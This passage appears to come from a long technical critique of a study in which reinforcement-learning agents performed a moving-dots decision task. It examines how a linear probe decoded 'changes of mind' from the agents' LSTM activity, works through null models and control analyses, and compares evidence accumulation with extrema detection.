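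People can answer more carefully when asked. The agents received no such instruction, so the team varied the discount factor instead, training 15 agents at each of four values: 0.96, 0.98, 0.99 and 1.0. At 0.96, a reward thirty steps away is worth 29% of its full value, while at 1.0 it keeps its full value. Agents with a higher discount factor answered later and more accurately. The fitted increase in mean response time was about 113 milliseconds for each 0.01 added to the discount factor. None of the four groups showed a significant bias towards left or right.

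This trade-off is between agents with different training histories. A person who is asked to be careful can slow down in the next block of trials, but the experiment did not test whether a trained agent could adjust its caution in this way.

### What single units did

The team treated the 64 summed filter outputs (the convolutional units) as a rough counterpart of area MT and the LSTM units as a counterpart of LIP. In each of the ten 180 Hz agents, they tested whether each unit's activity rose or fell linearly with coherence, separately for leftward and rightward motion. On average, 75% of the convolutional units showed this linear relationship for at least one direction. Their activity settled at a level that depended on motion strength, much as it does in MT neurons.

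For the LSTM units, the test used the change in activity rather than its level, because activity in LIP neurons rises faster when the motion is stronger. Of all the LSTM units, 72.9% passed; 66.0% were sensitive to both directions and about 7% to only one. Some of the units sensitive to both directions responded the same way to each, so they tracked the strength of the motion but not its direction.

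The LSTM test covers only the short stretch from the appearance of the dots to the first full step of motion. A unit that merely passed on the latest evidence would also change more over that stretch when the motion was strong. Plots that align the trials by the moment of the answer give better evidence of accumulation. In the example unit, activity builds up gradually before the answer, at a rate that depends on coherence. Some units also appeared to reach a common level just before the agent answered, and Wispinski and colleagues found the pattern most consistent with a threshold that falls as the trial goes on. Using motion pulses, Peixoto and colleagues had found signs of something similar in monkeys.

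### Fitting the probe

Wispinski and colleagues used the same kind of logistic regression probe as in the monkey experiments. They applied it to one 180 Hz agent that they chose as representative, and they state that the results extend to all the models they analysed. They describe the probe's input as "LSTM layer activity" but do not specify whether this means the hidden state or the cell state.

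They first dropped the trials in which the agent gave no answer, then sampled the same number of trials at each coherence. After z-scoring each unit, they fitted the weights using only the step at which the agent answered in each trial, and applied those weights to every other step. Like Kiani and colleagues, they tested the probe on a held-out tenth of the trials. Here, each tenth contained equal numbers of left and right answers.

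A probe that always guessed the agent's more frequent answer would be right 50.9% of the time, which the team treated as chance level. The preprint does not give the probe's accuracy. Wispinski plots it over time, from when the dots appear and over the last 200 milliseconds before the agent answers.

Fixed weights have the same advantage here as in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment. But all the fitting data come from an unusual moment, the step at which the agent stops waiting, and activity early in a trial may look quite different.

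A sign of this is that the average DV is 2.2, rather than 0, when the dots appear. A log odds of 2.2 means odds of about nine to one for "right" before any motion has reached the network, even though the agent answers left and right almost equally often.

Wispinski and colleagues ran neither an early-stop test nor a calibration test, which were the main reason to trust the monkeys' DV in the middle of a trial. Trust in the agent's whole DV trace therefore depends only on the fit at the moment of the answer.

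### Counting changes of mind

The team accounted for the offset by measuring from 2.2 instead of 0. It counted a trial as a change of mind if the DV had stayed at least 10 units beyond that baseline, on the side the agent did not finally choose, for at least four consecutive steps. This meant the DV had to exceed 12.2 if the final answer was "left" or fall below −7.8 if it was "right".

In an invented trial, the DV runs 2.2, 7.0, 12.6, 13.4, 13.0, 12.5, 4.1, −9.0, −18.0 and the agent answers "left". This trial counts because four readings in a row are above 12.2. It would not count if the last of those four had been 12.1. A trial in which the DV stayed at 11 for twenty steps before swinging to the left would not count either, even though 10 units, read literally as log odds, already mean odds of about 22,000 to one.

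Although the rule is therefore strict about size, its time requirement is only four steps, or 22 milliseconds at 180 Hz. The agent processes every frame three times, so four steps cover only two different frames. Kiani and colleagues had required the sign to hold for 150 milliseconds on either side of a crossing. A shorter window makes sense for an agent that answers much sooner than a monkey, but this one excludes only the briefest sign changes. The team reports qualitatively similar results for most of the values they tried, but does not specify which values gave different results.

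### The decoded changes

Changes of mind were less frequent when the motion was stronger. A regression of their frequency on the logarithm of coherence gave a slope of −0.33, with p = 0.001. The reported standard error, 0.006, does not fit this p-value. It would place the slope 55 standard errors from zero, and with the eight non-zero coherences in the plots, p would then be far smaller than 0.001. A standard error of about 0.06 would fit, so the reported one probably has an extra zero, which does not affect the direction of the result.

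Changes were also more often corrective than erroneous. The team tested the two counts against an even split and obtained a chi-squared of 43.28 (p = 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹). An even split would almost never produce such an imbalance by chance, but the size of the imbalance is unclear because the text gives neither count. The same chi-squared would mean that about 73% of changes were corrective if there were 200 in total, but only about 60% if there were 1,000. For comparison, 69% and 70% of the changes in Peixoto and colleagues' two monkeys were corrective.

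The trials in this test come from a single agent, so the tiny p-value applies only to that agent's trials, not to agents in general. The claim about the other agents is based on the team's statement that the results extend to them.

Wispinski and colleagues tested two of the three properties that Peixoto and colleagues had looked for in their monkeys. They did not test the third, that changes become rarer as a trial goes on, or report when in the trial the agent's changes occurred. The timing would be useful to know because a threshold that falls over time should leave less and less room for a large swing.

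### Agents with an arm, and thirteen people

The last of the four properties can be measured without a probe. Each of the ten arm agents controlled a simulated arm with a shoulder and an elbow, and answered by touching one of two targets. At each step the actor produced a probability distribution over the force at each joint, and in the tests the agent applied the most probable force. Its input also included the joint angles and speeds and the distance from the fingertip to each target.

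Thirteen students did a similar task for comparison. They reached about 30 centimetres forward to touch one of two circles on an upright screen. Each completed about 400 trials, got no feedback on accuracy, and rated their confidence after every trial.

People and agents took more curved paths when the motion was weak, and both sometimes set off towards one target but ended at the other.

| | 13 people | 10 arm agents |
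|---|---|---|
| Slope of overt changes of mind against coherence | −0.055 (p = 0.0015) | −0.20 (p = 0.024) |
| More corrective than erroneous changes | t(12) = 6.11 (p = 0.00003) | t(9) = 1.86 (p = 0.048) |

The results are clear for people but marginal for the agents. The agents' p-value of 0.048 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. That choice is defensible because the team had made a prediction, but a two-tailed test on the same data would give about 0.096. The paper also doesn't define how far a path had to turn to count as a change of mind, and the number of changes counted depends on that threshold.

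The dots kept moving until the finger touched a target, unlike in Resulaj and colleagues' experiment. A turn can therefore simply reflect what the person or agent saw during the reach. This must be the case for the agents, because their networks have no delays.

The training reward may have encouraged such turns as well. Arm agents earned a small bonus of up to 0.0015 per step, based on how far forward the fingertip was, because this helped them learn. The bonus rewards an agent for setting off before the evidence favours either side, and an agent that starts early has more to correct on the way.

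The agents also responded much faster than the humans. Wispinski's plots show response times on a scale of 600 milliseconds for the agents and 6 seconds for the humans.

### The critic as a stand-in for confidence

Confidence is often called one of the three pillars of choice behaviour, along with speed and accuracy, but an agent cannot rate its own confidence on a scale. Wispinski and colleagues instead used the critic's value output on the last step before the fingertip touched a target, when it is close to the predicted probability of being right.

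The critic's values were high for strong motion in either direction and lower for weak motion, and so were the people's confidence ratings. The team describes the two patterns as closely matched but reports no statistic for the match.

Any critic that had learned to predict reward would show some resemblance, because training pushes its output towards the average reward that follows each situation, and reward is more likely after strong motion. The published comparison does not show whether the critic's value tracks the evidence on individual trials or only the difficulty of the condition. A harder test would compare right and wrong answers at the same coherence. If the value were lower before errors, it would be tracking the evidence on individual trials.

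The word "confidence" also suggests something that the decision maker can use, for instance to decide whether to keep looking. The actor, which alone selects these agents' actions, may well compute something similar to the critic's value from the same LSTM activity, but the comparison with human ratings does not show that it does. Wispinski proposes, as an idea for future work, that people might be able to judge an agent's confidence by watching how directly it reaches. This would have the advantage of depending on the actor and not the critic.

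### The claims and their limits

Wispinski and colleagues conclude that their agents meet all four criteria for primate-like decision making. They take this as support for the theory that primates' decision mechanisms arose from the need to act on noisy information over time. They also report that the full set of properties did not reliably appear in agents that lacked a recurrent layer or were trained without noise in the stimulus.

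Evidence accumulation is close to the best possible solution for tasks like this one, so it may be unsurprising that training found something similar. Wispinski acknowledges that simple models with fewer than ten adjustable numbers already reproduce much of the same behaviour, but replies in the thesis that those models have accumulation built in, whereas the agents learned it from reward alone while also learning to see the motion and control their responses. This is a fair defence of using the agents to test where a mechanism could come from, but it depends on the agents really accumulating evidence, which their behaviour alone cannot establish.

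The team's stated limits are mostly biological. The units do not fire spikes, the training algorithm adjusts weights in a way that brains probably do not, and the network lacks the long-range feedback connections of a real cortex. Wispinski adds that choosing "left" from three actions is far simpler than controlling the muscles of an eye. Neither list of limits includes the probe, although all the evidence for the third property comes from it.

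Another limit that they name, the absence of internal noise, could be an advantage for anyone studying decoded changes of mind. The agent's LSTM layer starts every trial from zero, and in the tests the agent always takes the most probable action, so two trials with the same frames would produce exactly the same DV trace. The source of most decoded changes in Peixoto and colleagues' monkeys was unclear, but every swing of the agent's DV must come from the frames and how the fixed weights process them. An investigator could use the existing network to replay a trial with a decoded change, removing one coherent dot at a time to find out which of them produced the change. The team reports no analysis of this kind, so the cause of the agent's changes also remains unknown.

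## Could the readout look like this without any change of mind?

The agents have no internal noise, so a swing in the decoded DV cannot come from a random misfire, as it might in a brain. But the swing can still be unrelated to the decision. The LSTM layer carries forward whatever information was useful in training. That may include traces of the latest dots, the time since the trial began, and a preference for left or right, and the probe turns all of it into one number. If a burst of dots pushes that number below zero for a few steps while the eventual answer depends on something else, the plot will seem to show a change of mind when there was none.

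Judging how much of the published pattern this kind of noise could produce requires a null model, a calculation or simulation of what the data would look like if there were no changes of mind.

### Accuracy at the moment of the answer

In the monkey experiments, the probe could have failed. The electrodes sampled a small number of neurons in areas that might have had little to do with the decision, so an accuracy of 98% or 99% was a real finding. In the agent, the actor's scores depend on the output of the LSTM layer and nothing else, so the 128 hidden-state values at the answer step fix the answer completely. A linear probe can fall short of 100% only because the layers between the LSTM and the scores bend the relation, or because the fit is poor. (If the probe reads the cell state, the output gates also come in between.)

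High accuracy at that step therefore follows from the wiring. One would expect it whether the agent adds up evidence, waits for one strong sample, or chooses its answer at the first frame and then waits.

Very high accuracy also makes the scale of the DV unreliable. If a flat boundary separates every left answer from every right one in the fitting data, logistic regression can always make those answers more probable by scaling up the weights, so the weights have no best size. Their fitted size then depends on the software's settings or on a penalty for large weights, which Kiani and colleagues used and Wispinski and colleagues do not mention. Doubling the weights and the constant would leave every predicted side the same but turn a wobble of 6 units into one of 12. The strictness of requiring a change to reach 10 units beyond the baseline therefore depends on how large the other DVs in the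 same fit are.

### How often noise would look like a correction

Suppose the sign of the DV at some early moment is random, with either sign equally likely, and independent of the dots and the agent's final answer. Suppose also that the final answer is correct with probability a. An apparent change is corrective if the early sign was wrong and the final answer is right, which has probability ½ × a. It is erroneous if the early sign was right and the final answer is wrong, which has probability ½ × (1 − a). The ratio of corrective to erroneous changes is therefore a to 1 − a.

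The 60 Hz agents were right on about 93% of trials. At that accuracy, coin tosses would yield about 13 corrective changes for every erroneous one. In a hard condition with 60% accuracy, the ratio would be 1.5 to 1.

For N coin-toss changes, a test against an even split gives a chi-squared of about N(2a − 1)², so it is easy to work out how many it would take to match the 43.28 that Wispinski and colleagues obtained:

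| Final accuracy | Corrective to erroneous | Coin-toss changes needed for a chi-squared of 43 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | about 1,080 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | about 173 |
| 93% | 13 to 1 | about 59 |

Noise should produce an even split only if the agent's answers were guesses. The tiny p-value rules out guessing, which nobody thought the agent was doing.

The coin need not be fair, which matters because the agent's DV starts at an average of 2.2. An early DV that leans right produces too many apparent changes on trials that end left and too few on trials that end right. These distortions cancel, leaving the ratio unchanged, as long as leftward and rightward trials are equally common and the agent is equally accurate on both.

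The same ratio can arise even when the early DV is informative. An agent could commit to a choice immediately and never change it, while the probe gets the side wrong on a random 10% of early readings. These misreadings are equally likely on correct and incorrect trials, so they also produce "corrections" and "errors" in the ratio a to 1 − a.

Let s be the share of trials on which the early sign is on the correct side, and let a be the accuracy of the final answer. The share of corrective changes minus the share of erroneous ones always equals a − s, even if the early sign and the final answer are not independent, because a correction turns a wrong sign into a right answer and an error does the reverse. If the early sign is a fair coin and accuracy is 93%, the shares are 46.5% and 3.5%, and the difference is 43 percentage points, or 93 − 50. Finding more corrections than errors between a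 fixed early moment and the end therefore means only that the early sign was right less often than the final answer. This will be true of any probe that starts near chance if the agent performs clearly better than chance.

### Why a better benchmark does not rescue the ratio

Genuine changes of mind can also produce a ratio of a to 1 − a, so replacing 50:50 with that ratio would not fix the test.

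An ideal observer adds up evidence perfectly, knows how strong the motion is, and answers when the sum reaches plus or minus log 19. At the upper bound, the odds that the dots move right are 19 to 1, whatever route the sum took. Ignoring the small overshoot from the last sample, a trial that first sank to −1.4 and then climbed to the bound, like the invented one with eleven samples, has the same 95% chance of being correct as a trial that climbed steadily. This observer's real reversals are therefore corrective 95% of the time, as coin tosses at 95% accuracy would be.

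Wispinski and colleagues saw signs that their agents' decision threshold falls over time. With such a threshold, lower accuracy on change trials would not distinguish real changes of mind from noise. Trials with a real reversal tend to last longer, so they end at a lower threshold and are less often correct. Random sign flips are also more common on long trials, because they have more time to occur, so noise would lower the accuracy of change trials too.

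Kiani and colleagues made a similar comparison and found no difference in accuracy between comparable trials with and without a decoded change (p = 0.92). They attribute this to a bad start on the change trials. They may be right, but independent misreadings would also produce equal accuracy.

Overt changes of mind in people, which can be seen without a decoder, can fail to correct errors reliably. Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, showed eleven volunteers 800 milliseconds of moving dots and told them to answer with a mouse only after the dots had gone. On 3% of trials the cursor moved towards one target and then turned to the other. In 72% of these cases the turn came more than 450 milliseconds after the dots had ended, probably too late for motion signals still in transit to explain it. Trials with a turn were less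 accurate than trials without one, and were more accurate than chance only at coherences of 12.8% and 25.6%, so at the lowest coherences these real changes did not reliably correct errors. An excess of corrections is therefore neither enough to establish a change of mind nor necessary for one.

### Why hard trials would show more changes

The other regularity Wispinski and colleagues tested is that decoded changes become more frequent as the motion gets weaker. A single coin toss would not produce this, because its odds are the same at every coherence. But the rule for counting changes covers every step before the answer, and the agent takes longer to answer when the motion is weak, which gives more chances for a change to be counted.

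Suppose that the DV has a 2% chance, at each of several independent looks, of satisfying the rule on the side opposite to the eventual answer. An easy trial that lasts five looks will show a "change" with probability 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. A hard trial that lasts twenty looks will show one with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. With 1,000 trials of each kind, and accuracies of 60% and 99%, the counts come out like this:

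| | Hard trials | Easy trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a "change" | 332 | 96 | 428 |
| Corrective | 199 | 95 | 294 |
| Erroneous | 133 | 1 | 134 |

These invented data contain no change of mind, but they show both published regularities. Apparent changes are more than three times as frequent on hard trials, and 69% of them are corrections (chi-squared of about 60 against an even split). The share of corrections was much the same in Peixoto and colleagues' two monkeys. That match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, but the data show that noise can produce shares of this size.

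Weak motion adds to the problem of longer trials, because the DV then tends to grow slowly and stay near zero for longer, where a small wobble can change its sign. If a steady preference grows during the trial, the same wobble will change the sign less and less often, so apparent changes become rarer with time and the last crossing comes earlier when the motion is strong, as in monkeys. With independent misreadings and no changes of mind, the rise in Kiani and colleagues' accuracy from 76% to 87% over the delay would by itself cut the disagreement between two readings from 36% (2 × 0.24 × 0.76) to 23% (2 × 0.13 × 0.87). They also found that the excess of corrections grew with motion strength, which again follows from the ratio of a to 1 − a, because accuracy grows with motion strength.

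A growing DV, some jitter and an animal that does better on easy trials are therefore enough to produce the regularities that Peixoto and colleagues called "not foreordained". The argument that the monkeys' DV followed a changing decision depends on the trials the researchers stopped early.

### What would count as evidence

Some comparisons survive these objections. Kaufman and colleagues effectively measured their null rate when they applied the same probe and rule to forced and free choices, and found large swings on 2% of forced-choice trials and 13% of free-choice trials. Any jitter in the probe was present in both. They also faced a version of the agent's offset, because in most datasets their decoder tended to register "left" before the maze appeared. To check whether this bias was creating false changes, they looked at the last switch on each trial that had a swing. Left-to-right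 switches were more common in three datasets, right-to-left in three others, and the seventh was a tie, so the bias was probably not responsible. The same count would be easy to make in the agent.

They also fitted separate decoders to their two motor areas. In the five datasets with the best decoding, the two decoders indicated the same side at 67% to 86% of time points, about as often as expected from their separate accuracies, and many individual swings appeared in both. An investigator could split the agent's LSTM units into two random halves and fit a decoder to each. Agreement between the halves would make it less likely that the swings are a quirk of the fit, but they could still simply reflect the latest dots, because both halves receive the same input.

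Comparing how often changes occur in the agent's hard and easy trials would require equal trial lengths or a rate per step. Even then, the null model would have to include the slower growth of the DV on hard trials.

One way to build that model is to recombine real trials. Investigators cut each DV trace some steps before the answer, since the last steps are bound to agree with it. They pair each shortened trace with the final answer from another trial with the same coherence, dot direction and response time. This keeps the agent's accuracy, the trial lengths, the offset and all the jitter, and removes only the link between the early DV and the answer on the same trial. Investigators then apply the same counting rule to the real and recombined trials.

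If the early DV does reflect a preference, the real trials should have fewer changes than the recombined ones, because an agent that leans left early is more likely to answer "left", and a trial where it does so has no change. Suppose that in a hard condition the agent is right on 60% of trials and the early sign is on the correct side on 55%. The early sign and the final answer will then differ on about 49% of recombined trials (0.55 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.6). If they differ on only 30% of real trials, the early DV is related to the coming answer beyond what the coherence and direction can explain.

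That result would apply to the traces as a group. Some of the remaining 30% might be real changes of mind and others might be noise, and counting traces does not identify which ones are real.

### Arbitrary labels as a baseline

Probes of language models can also score well for reasons unrelated to what researchers want to know. As a baseline, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probe to predict that label from the model's activity. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy when the task was to label words as nouns, verbs and so on.

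Selectivity also distinguished representations with similar accuracy. On the same labelling task, one layer of the language model ELMo was about as accurate as a random representation but much more selective.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticised this method because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, which makes the control a test of pure memorising and rather unlike language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probe read a random model instead of a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as on the probe, so selectivity does not isolate the probe's contribution as neatly as intended.

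Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, presents high selectivity as a sign that the activity genuinely encodes the property of interest. The agent's wiring already makes it certain that the activity encodes its answer. Giving each trial a random label would add little, because the team tested its probe on held-out trials, where memorised labels don't help and accuracy would fall to about 50%.

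More recent controls fit the agent's problem better because they keep the structure that a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that separate a language model's successful hidden states from its failed ones at different positions in a text. Success rates vary with position, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control measures how well the probe can read position by giving every state at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps the success rates the same but removes the link between labels and individual cases. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUROC (the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure) than the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in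 the other.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) used a related control on networks that track a changing quantity through a sequence. It swapped whole runs of labels between sequences, which preserves how the labels change over time. On one task, tracking whether a count is odd or even, probes with swapped labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% baseline, while the real probes reached nearly 100%.

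For the motion agent, position corresponds to elapsed time. A useful control would shuffle the agent's answers among trials with the same elapsed time, coherence and direction. In a condition with 60% accuracy, a probe that reads only the direction of the dots predicts 60% of both the real and the shuffled answers. A probe that reads the agent's preference should predict the real answers better than the shuffled ones. The control has no power on the easiest trials, because nearly all the answers are the same. Pooling results over all coherences would hide this.

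### The input, an untrained network and an agent without memory

Peixoto and colleagues' series of regressions, which started with the motion on the screen and added the DV last, is a good template for a baseline that uses only the input. In an agent without internal noise, this baseline has to be simple and specific, because a sufficiently flexible model of the input could predict every answer without using any activity from the LSTM layer.

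A suitable candidate is the output of the 64 filters at a single step, which feeds the LSTM layer and could be read by the same kind of probe. If this probe shows as many changes of mind as the probe on the LSTM layer, and at the same moments, the published changes may be little more than variation in the current dots. The other candidate is a running sum of the motion, which Wispinski and colleagues' hand-built filters could supply. *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions* uses clicks on the left and right as evidence, and plots the running difference between the two counts alongside the decoded changes. That difference rarely changed sign, so the decoded changes did not simply copy the summed input.

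An untrained network with the same layers and random weights shows how much a probe can extract from the architecture alone. Even with random weights, a recurrent network keeps some trace of recent input. If a unit's forget gate is at 0.5, a sample still has a sixteenth of its original weight four steps later. For a fair comparison, the untrained network receives the frames that the trained agent saw, and the probe predicts the trained agent's answers at each step, since the untrained agent's own answers would be of little interest. Only the probe's improvement over this baseline when it reads the trained network can be attributed to training.

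An agent without memory is probably the most revealing baseline, and Wispinski and colleagues have already trained nine. These agents have an ordinary layer of 128 units in place of the LSTM, so the same probe could be applied to them. They learned the task faster than the recurrent agents, and their choices and response times depended on coherence in a similar way. But in the example unit, decision-related activity appeared only on the step before the answer. The team concluded that these agents used extrema detection, which means waiting for one strong sample.

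Such an agent has no running preference to change. Its activity at any moment reflects the last four frames, which on a hard trial will often point the wrong way, but its final answers are still accurate. By the arithmetic above, its apparent changes of mind should be mostly corrective, and they should be more frequent on hard trials, where it waits longer. The four-step rule might not exclude them, since two misleading frames in a row are enough to satisfy it. Only fitting the probe would show whether the DV would also swing by 10 units. If it did so about as often as in the recurrent agent, the counting rule would have failed, because it would be detecting changes of mind in an agent that cannot have them.

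Agents the team trained only on 100% coherence could serve as another check. They have an LSTM layer, but on average they did no better than the hand-built model that uses one step of motion.

Wispinski and colleagues report none of these baselines for their probe. Adding them would take little new computation, because the networks already exist or take seconds to create, and running them produces the recordings.

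### Stopping an agent early

Investigators can run a stronger version of the early-stop test on an agent than on a monkey. A monkey can answer only once per trial, but investigators can copy an agent's state at every step and let each copy answer while the original trial continues.

The investigator runs a trial and, at step t, saves the hidden state and the cell state of all 128 LSTM units, together with the last four frames and the agent's previous action and reward. The investigator then makes the copy answer and repeats this at other steps. In an invented trial with a decoded change, measured from the baseline, there are two clear outcomes:

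| Step | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded DV | −12 | −11 | +4 | +15 |
| Forced answer if the change is real | left | left | right | right |
| Forced answer if the change is noise | right | right | right | right |

With enough trials, the same data would also give a calibration curve. A copied agent always gives the same answer, so the investigator would have to group many copies with similar DVs and count how often they answer "right". This is not yet a causal intervention, because it doesn't alter the activity that the probe reads.

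The simplest way to force an answer is to remove "wait" from the three actions and have the agent choose left or right, whichever is more probable under its policy. The forced answer is then the sign of the policy's log odds of right against left.

Those odds may mean little while the agent is waiting. Suppose "wait" has a probability of 99.8%, left 0.15% and right 0.05%. The policy favours left by three to one, but during training the agent would have answered in such a state only once in 500 visits, so this preference would rarely have affected its reward. When the agent waits, training adjusts the left and right scores only in proportion to their tiny probabilities. Some training methods add a bonus that keeps action probabilities from falling too low, but in these agents its coefficient was zero. If the probe and the forced answer disagree early in a trial, the probe may be wrong, or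 the policy's preference between left and right may be poorly trained.

The accuracy of the forced answers would help decide between these. If they are about as accurate as the hand-built model after the same number of motion steps, the agent's left and right scores reflect the evidence so far well, and a disagreement counts against the probe. If the forced answers are near chance while the probe predicts the direction well, the information is in the LSTM layer but the policy is not yet using it to choose a side.

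Alternatively, the investigator can blank the screen and let the copied agent answer in its own time. This gives the network a chance to turn its state into an answer, but it puts the agent in a situation it has hardly met. In training, the dots vanished only after the agent had answered or when the trial ran out. The agents also learned to withhold answers outside the motion period, so an agent that keeps waiting at a blank screen may be doing so because of that training, whichever answer it favors. Leaving the "task on" signal active with no dots would also be unfamiliar to the agent.

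A third method keeps the input familiar to the agent. From each saved state, the investigator runs a few hundred continuations with different 0% coherence dots, which favour neither side on average, and records how many end in "right". If 80% of continuations end in "left" from a state saved before the crossing, and 80% end in "right" from a state saved after it, the agent's state has really moved from one side to the other. The percentage ending in "right" also gives a graded measure from a single trial. However, it shows where the agent is likely to end up after more noise, which can differ from what it would answer now because the noise will often overturn a weak preference.

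Training could remove most of these difficulties. If the dots stopped unpredictably on some training trials and the agent then earned a reward only for answering at once, it would have to keep a usable answer ready throughout. Early stops in the test would then be familiar to the agent, as they were to the monkeys. But the new agent might decide differently from the old one, for example by committing sooner. To study the existing agents, an investigator could freeze their LSTM layer and train only a new output branch on the interrupted trials. This would leave the recorded activity unchanged, but the new branch would itself be a kind of probe, trained on reward instead of past choices. Its answers would show what information is available in the LSTM layer, but not what the original actor would have done.

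Wispinski and colleagues report no test of any of these kinds.

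## Which variable does the agent decide with, when several can be read?

Passing every early-stop test might not show how an agent reaches its choice. If a copied agent always answered on the side that the decoded DV favoured, the DV would be tracking a real preference. But that preference might come from a running total of the motion, one unusually strong burst of dots, or some other quantity that mostly favours the same side, and a probe could predict the answer in each case.

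### A running total or one strong sample

An observer who uses extrema detection answers at the first sample whose evidence reaches a threshold and ignores weaker samples. *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions* gives the rule as |mᵢ| ≥ θ, where mᵢ is the evidence in sample i and θ is the threshold.

Suppose an extrema detector answers when a single sample passes a threshold of 2 in either direction, and an accumulator adds samples until the total passes a bound of 2.37 in either direction. Both see the samples +0.8, +0.9, −2.1, +0.9, +1.0 and +1.1. The extrema detector answers "left" at the third sample. The accumulator's total is −0.4 at that point and reaches +2.6 at the sixth, so it answers "right".

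Although they disagree on this trial, their averages over many trials are very similar. Suppose that each sample is drawn at random from a normal distribution with a mean equal to the motion strength and a standard deviation of 1. The accumulation columns below use formulas from *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making* (Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues, 2020) and ignore the small overshoot past the bound.

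| Strength | Accuracy from one sample | Accuracy, extrema detection | Accuracy, accumulation | Average samples, extrema detection | Average samples, accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 22.0 | 5.6 |
| 0.25 | 60% | 77% | 77% | 19.1 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 91% | 91% | 13.7 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 84% | 99% | 99% | 6.2 | 2.3 |

At a strength of 0.5, a sample lands above +2 on 6.7% of draws and below −2 on 0.6%, so the extrema detector is right on 6.7/(6.7 + 0.6), or about 91%, of trials. It never combines samples, but it does better than the 69% accuracy of a single random sample because it responds only to strong samples, which are more often right.

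The two observers are equally accurate at every motion strength, and both are slower when it is weak. The extrema detector needs about three to four times as many samples, but an experimenter who has only choices and response times cannot count them.

### Two unknowns in people, and none in an agent

Stine and colleagues simulated accumulation and extrema detection in several standard kinds of experiment and found the same resemblance. Both strategies improve with longer viewing, so that improvement is not reliable evidence of accumulation. An accumulator improves by averaging out noise, while an extrema detector improves because a longer display is more likely to include a strong sample, so it has to guess less often. Experimenters also use brief pulses of motion to measure how much each moment affects the decision, but under both strategies the pulses can appear to matter equally throughout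 a trial.

The resemblance depends on two unknowns: how clearly a single sample separates left from right, and the non-decision time, which is the part of the response time spent seeing the dots and moving. Extrema detection can match an accumulator's accuracy and speed if its samples are clearer and its non-decision time is longer, typically by 50 to 150 milliseconds. When Stine and colleagues fitted both models to six people's response times, the extrema model needed samples four to almost seven times as clear as the accumulator's.

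Large amounts of data help identify the strategy, but experiments rarely collect enough. With 120 simulated trials per dataset, a standard model comparison gave no strong support to either strategy in 181 of 200 datasets. With 1,200 trials, it was inconclusive in 63 of 200. With 12,000 trials, it strongly favoured the right strategy in 199 of 200.

The team therefore used experiments to constrain both unknowns. People responded as fast as they could to 100% coherent motion, which takes almost no time to judge, and the team used these response times as the non-decision time. The clarity estimated from trials in which people chose when to answer also had to explain their choices in trials where the experimenter set the viewing time. Under these constraints, extrema detection failed at least one check for every person. Accumulation without loss explained three people's data well. Two others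 seemed to lose old evidence, with a time constant of about 0.8 seconds, and no model explained the sixth person's data.

An investigator can measure both unknowns directly in an agent. The outputs of the 64 filters show how clearly each sample separates left from right, and the network has no sensory or motor delays. From these outputs and the agent's response times, the investigator could calculate how accurate an equally fast extrema detector would be. If the agent were clearly more accurate, it would have to be combining samples.

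Accumulation is also a matter of degree. If an LSTM unit's forget gate stays at 0.9, about 35% of a sample remains after ten steps, or a sixth of a second in a 60 Hz agent. An investigator can ask how long a sample affects the choice without having to classify the agent as accumulating or not.

### The two altered agents

Wispinski and colleagues' hand-built motion detector scores 80.3% from one sample. They used this score as a minimum and would have excluded any agent that fell below it. Two sets of nine altered agents show that this threshold can establish little.

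The agents trained only on noiseless motion had an average accuracy close to the line and not significantly different from it (p = 0.54). This makes sense because one sample is enough when every dot moves the right way, and discounting reduces the value of a later reward. Training therefore gave these agents no incentive to use their LSTM layer to accumulate evidence. Wispinski and colleagues conclude that noise in training was critical for accumulation to emerge. The average accuracy is consistent with agents answering from one sample, but agents that combined several samples badly could also produce it.

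The agents without a recurrent layer were trained on noisy motion and ended well above the line (t(8) = 41.11, p = 6.75 × 10⁻¹¹). Their example unit changes only on the step before the answer, which suggests extrema detection.

A single unit is weak evidence, but the agent's architecture is stronger evidence. While such an agent waits, its previous action is always "wait" and its previous reward is always 0, so its only information about the direction comes from the latest four frames, which contain one shift of one set of dots. It cannot store a total, so it must have beaten the line by choosing which sample to answer on, as the extrema detector in the table does.

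Accuracy above 80.3% therefore does not show accumulation, either in these agents or in the recurrent ones. Comparing agents with the three-step figure of 89.1% would not solve the problem, because accuracy means little here without the time the agent took to decide. In the invented example, raising the extrema detector's threshold from 2 to 3 lifts its accuracy at a strength of 0.5 from 91% to 96%, but it then waits for 155 samples on average.

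The gradual build-up in the recurrent agents' LSTM units is better evidence. But a layer of 128 units can hold many quantities at once, and some of those quantities may not influence the answer. Recordings from mice show that this can happen in a brain.

### Two ways to count failures

Cazettes, Mazzucato and colleagues (2023), in *A reservoir of foraging decision variables in the mouse brain*, studied when a mouse gives up on one of two feeding sites. While a site was active, 90% of licks at its spout brought a reward. After each lick there was a 30% chance that the site would run dry and the other one would become active. The mouse could leave at any time by running on a treadmill.

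A reward proves that the site was active at that lick, but a lick can also fail at an active site. After a rewarded lick, the site has a 30% chance of being dry by the next one. If that lick fails, the chance rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 81%, and a second failure raises it to about 98%. Rewards before the latest one make no difference. A mouse that infers the hidden state of the site should therefore count failures since the last reward. Cazettes and colleagues call this variable "consecutive failures".

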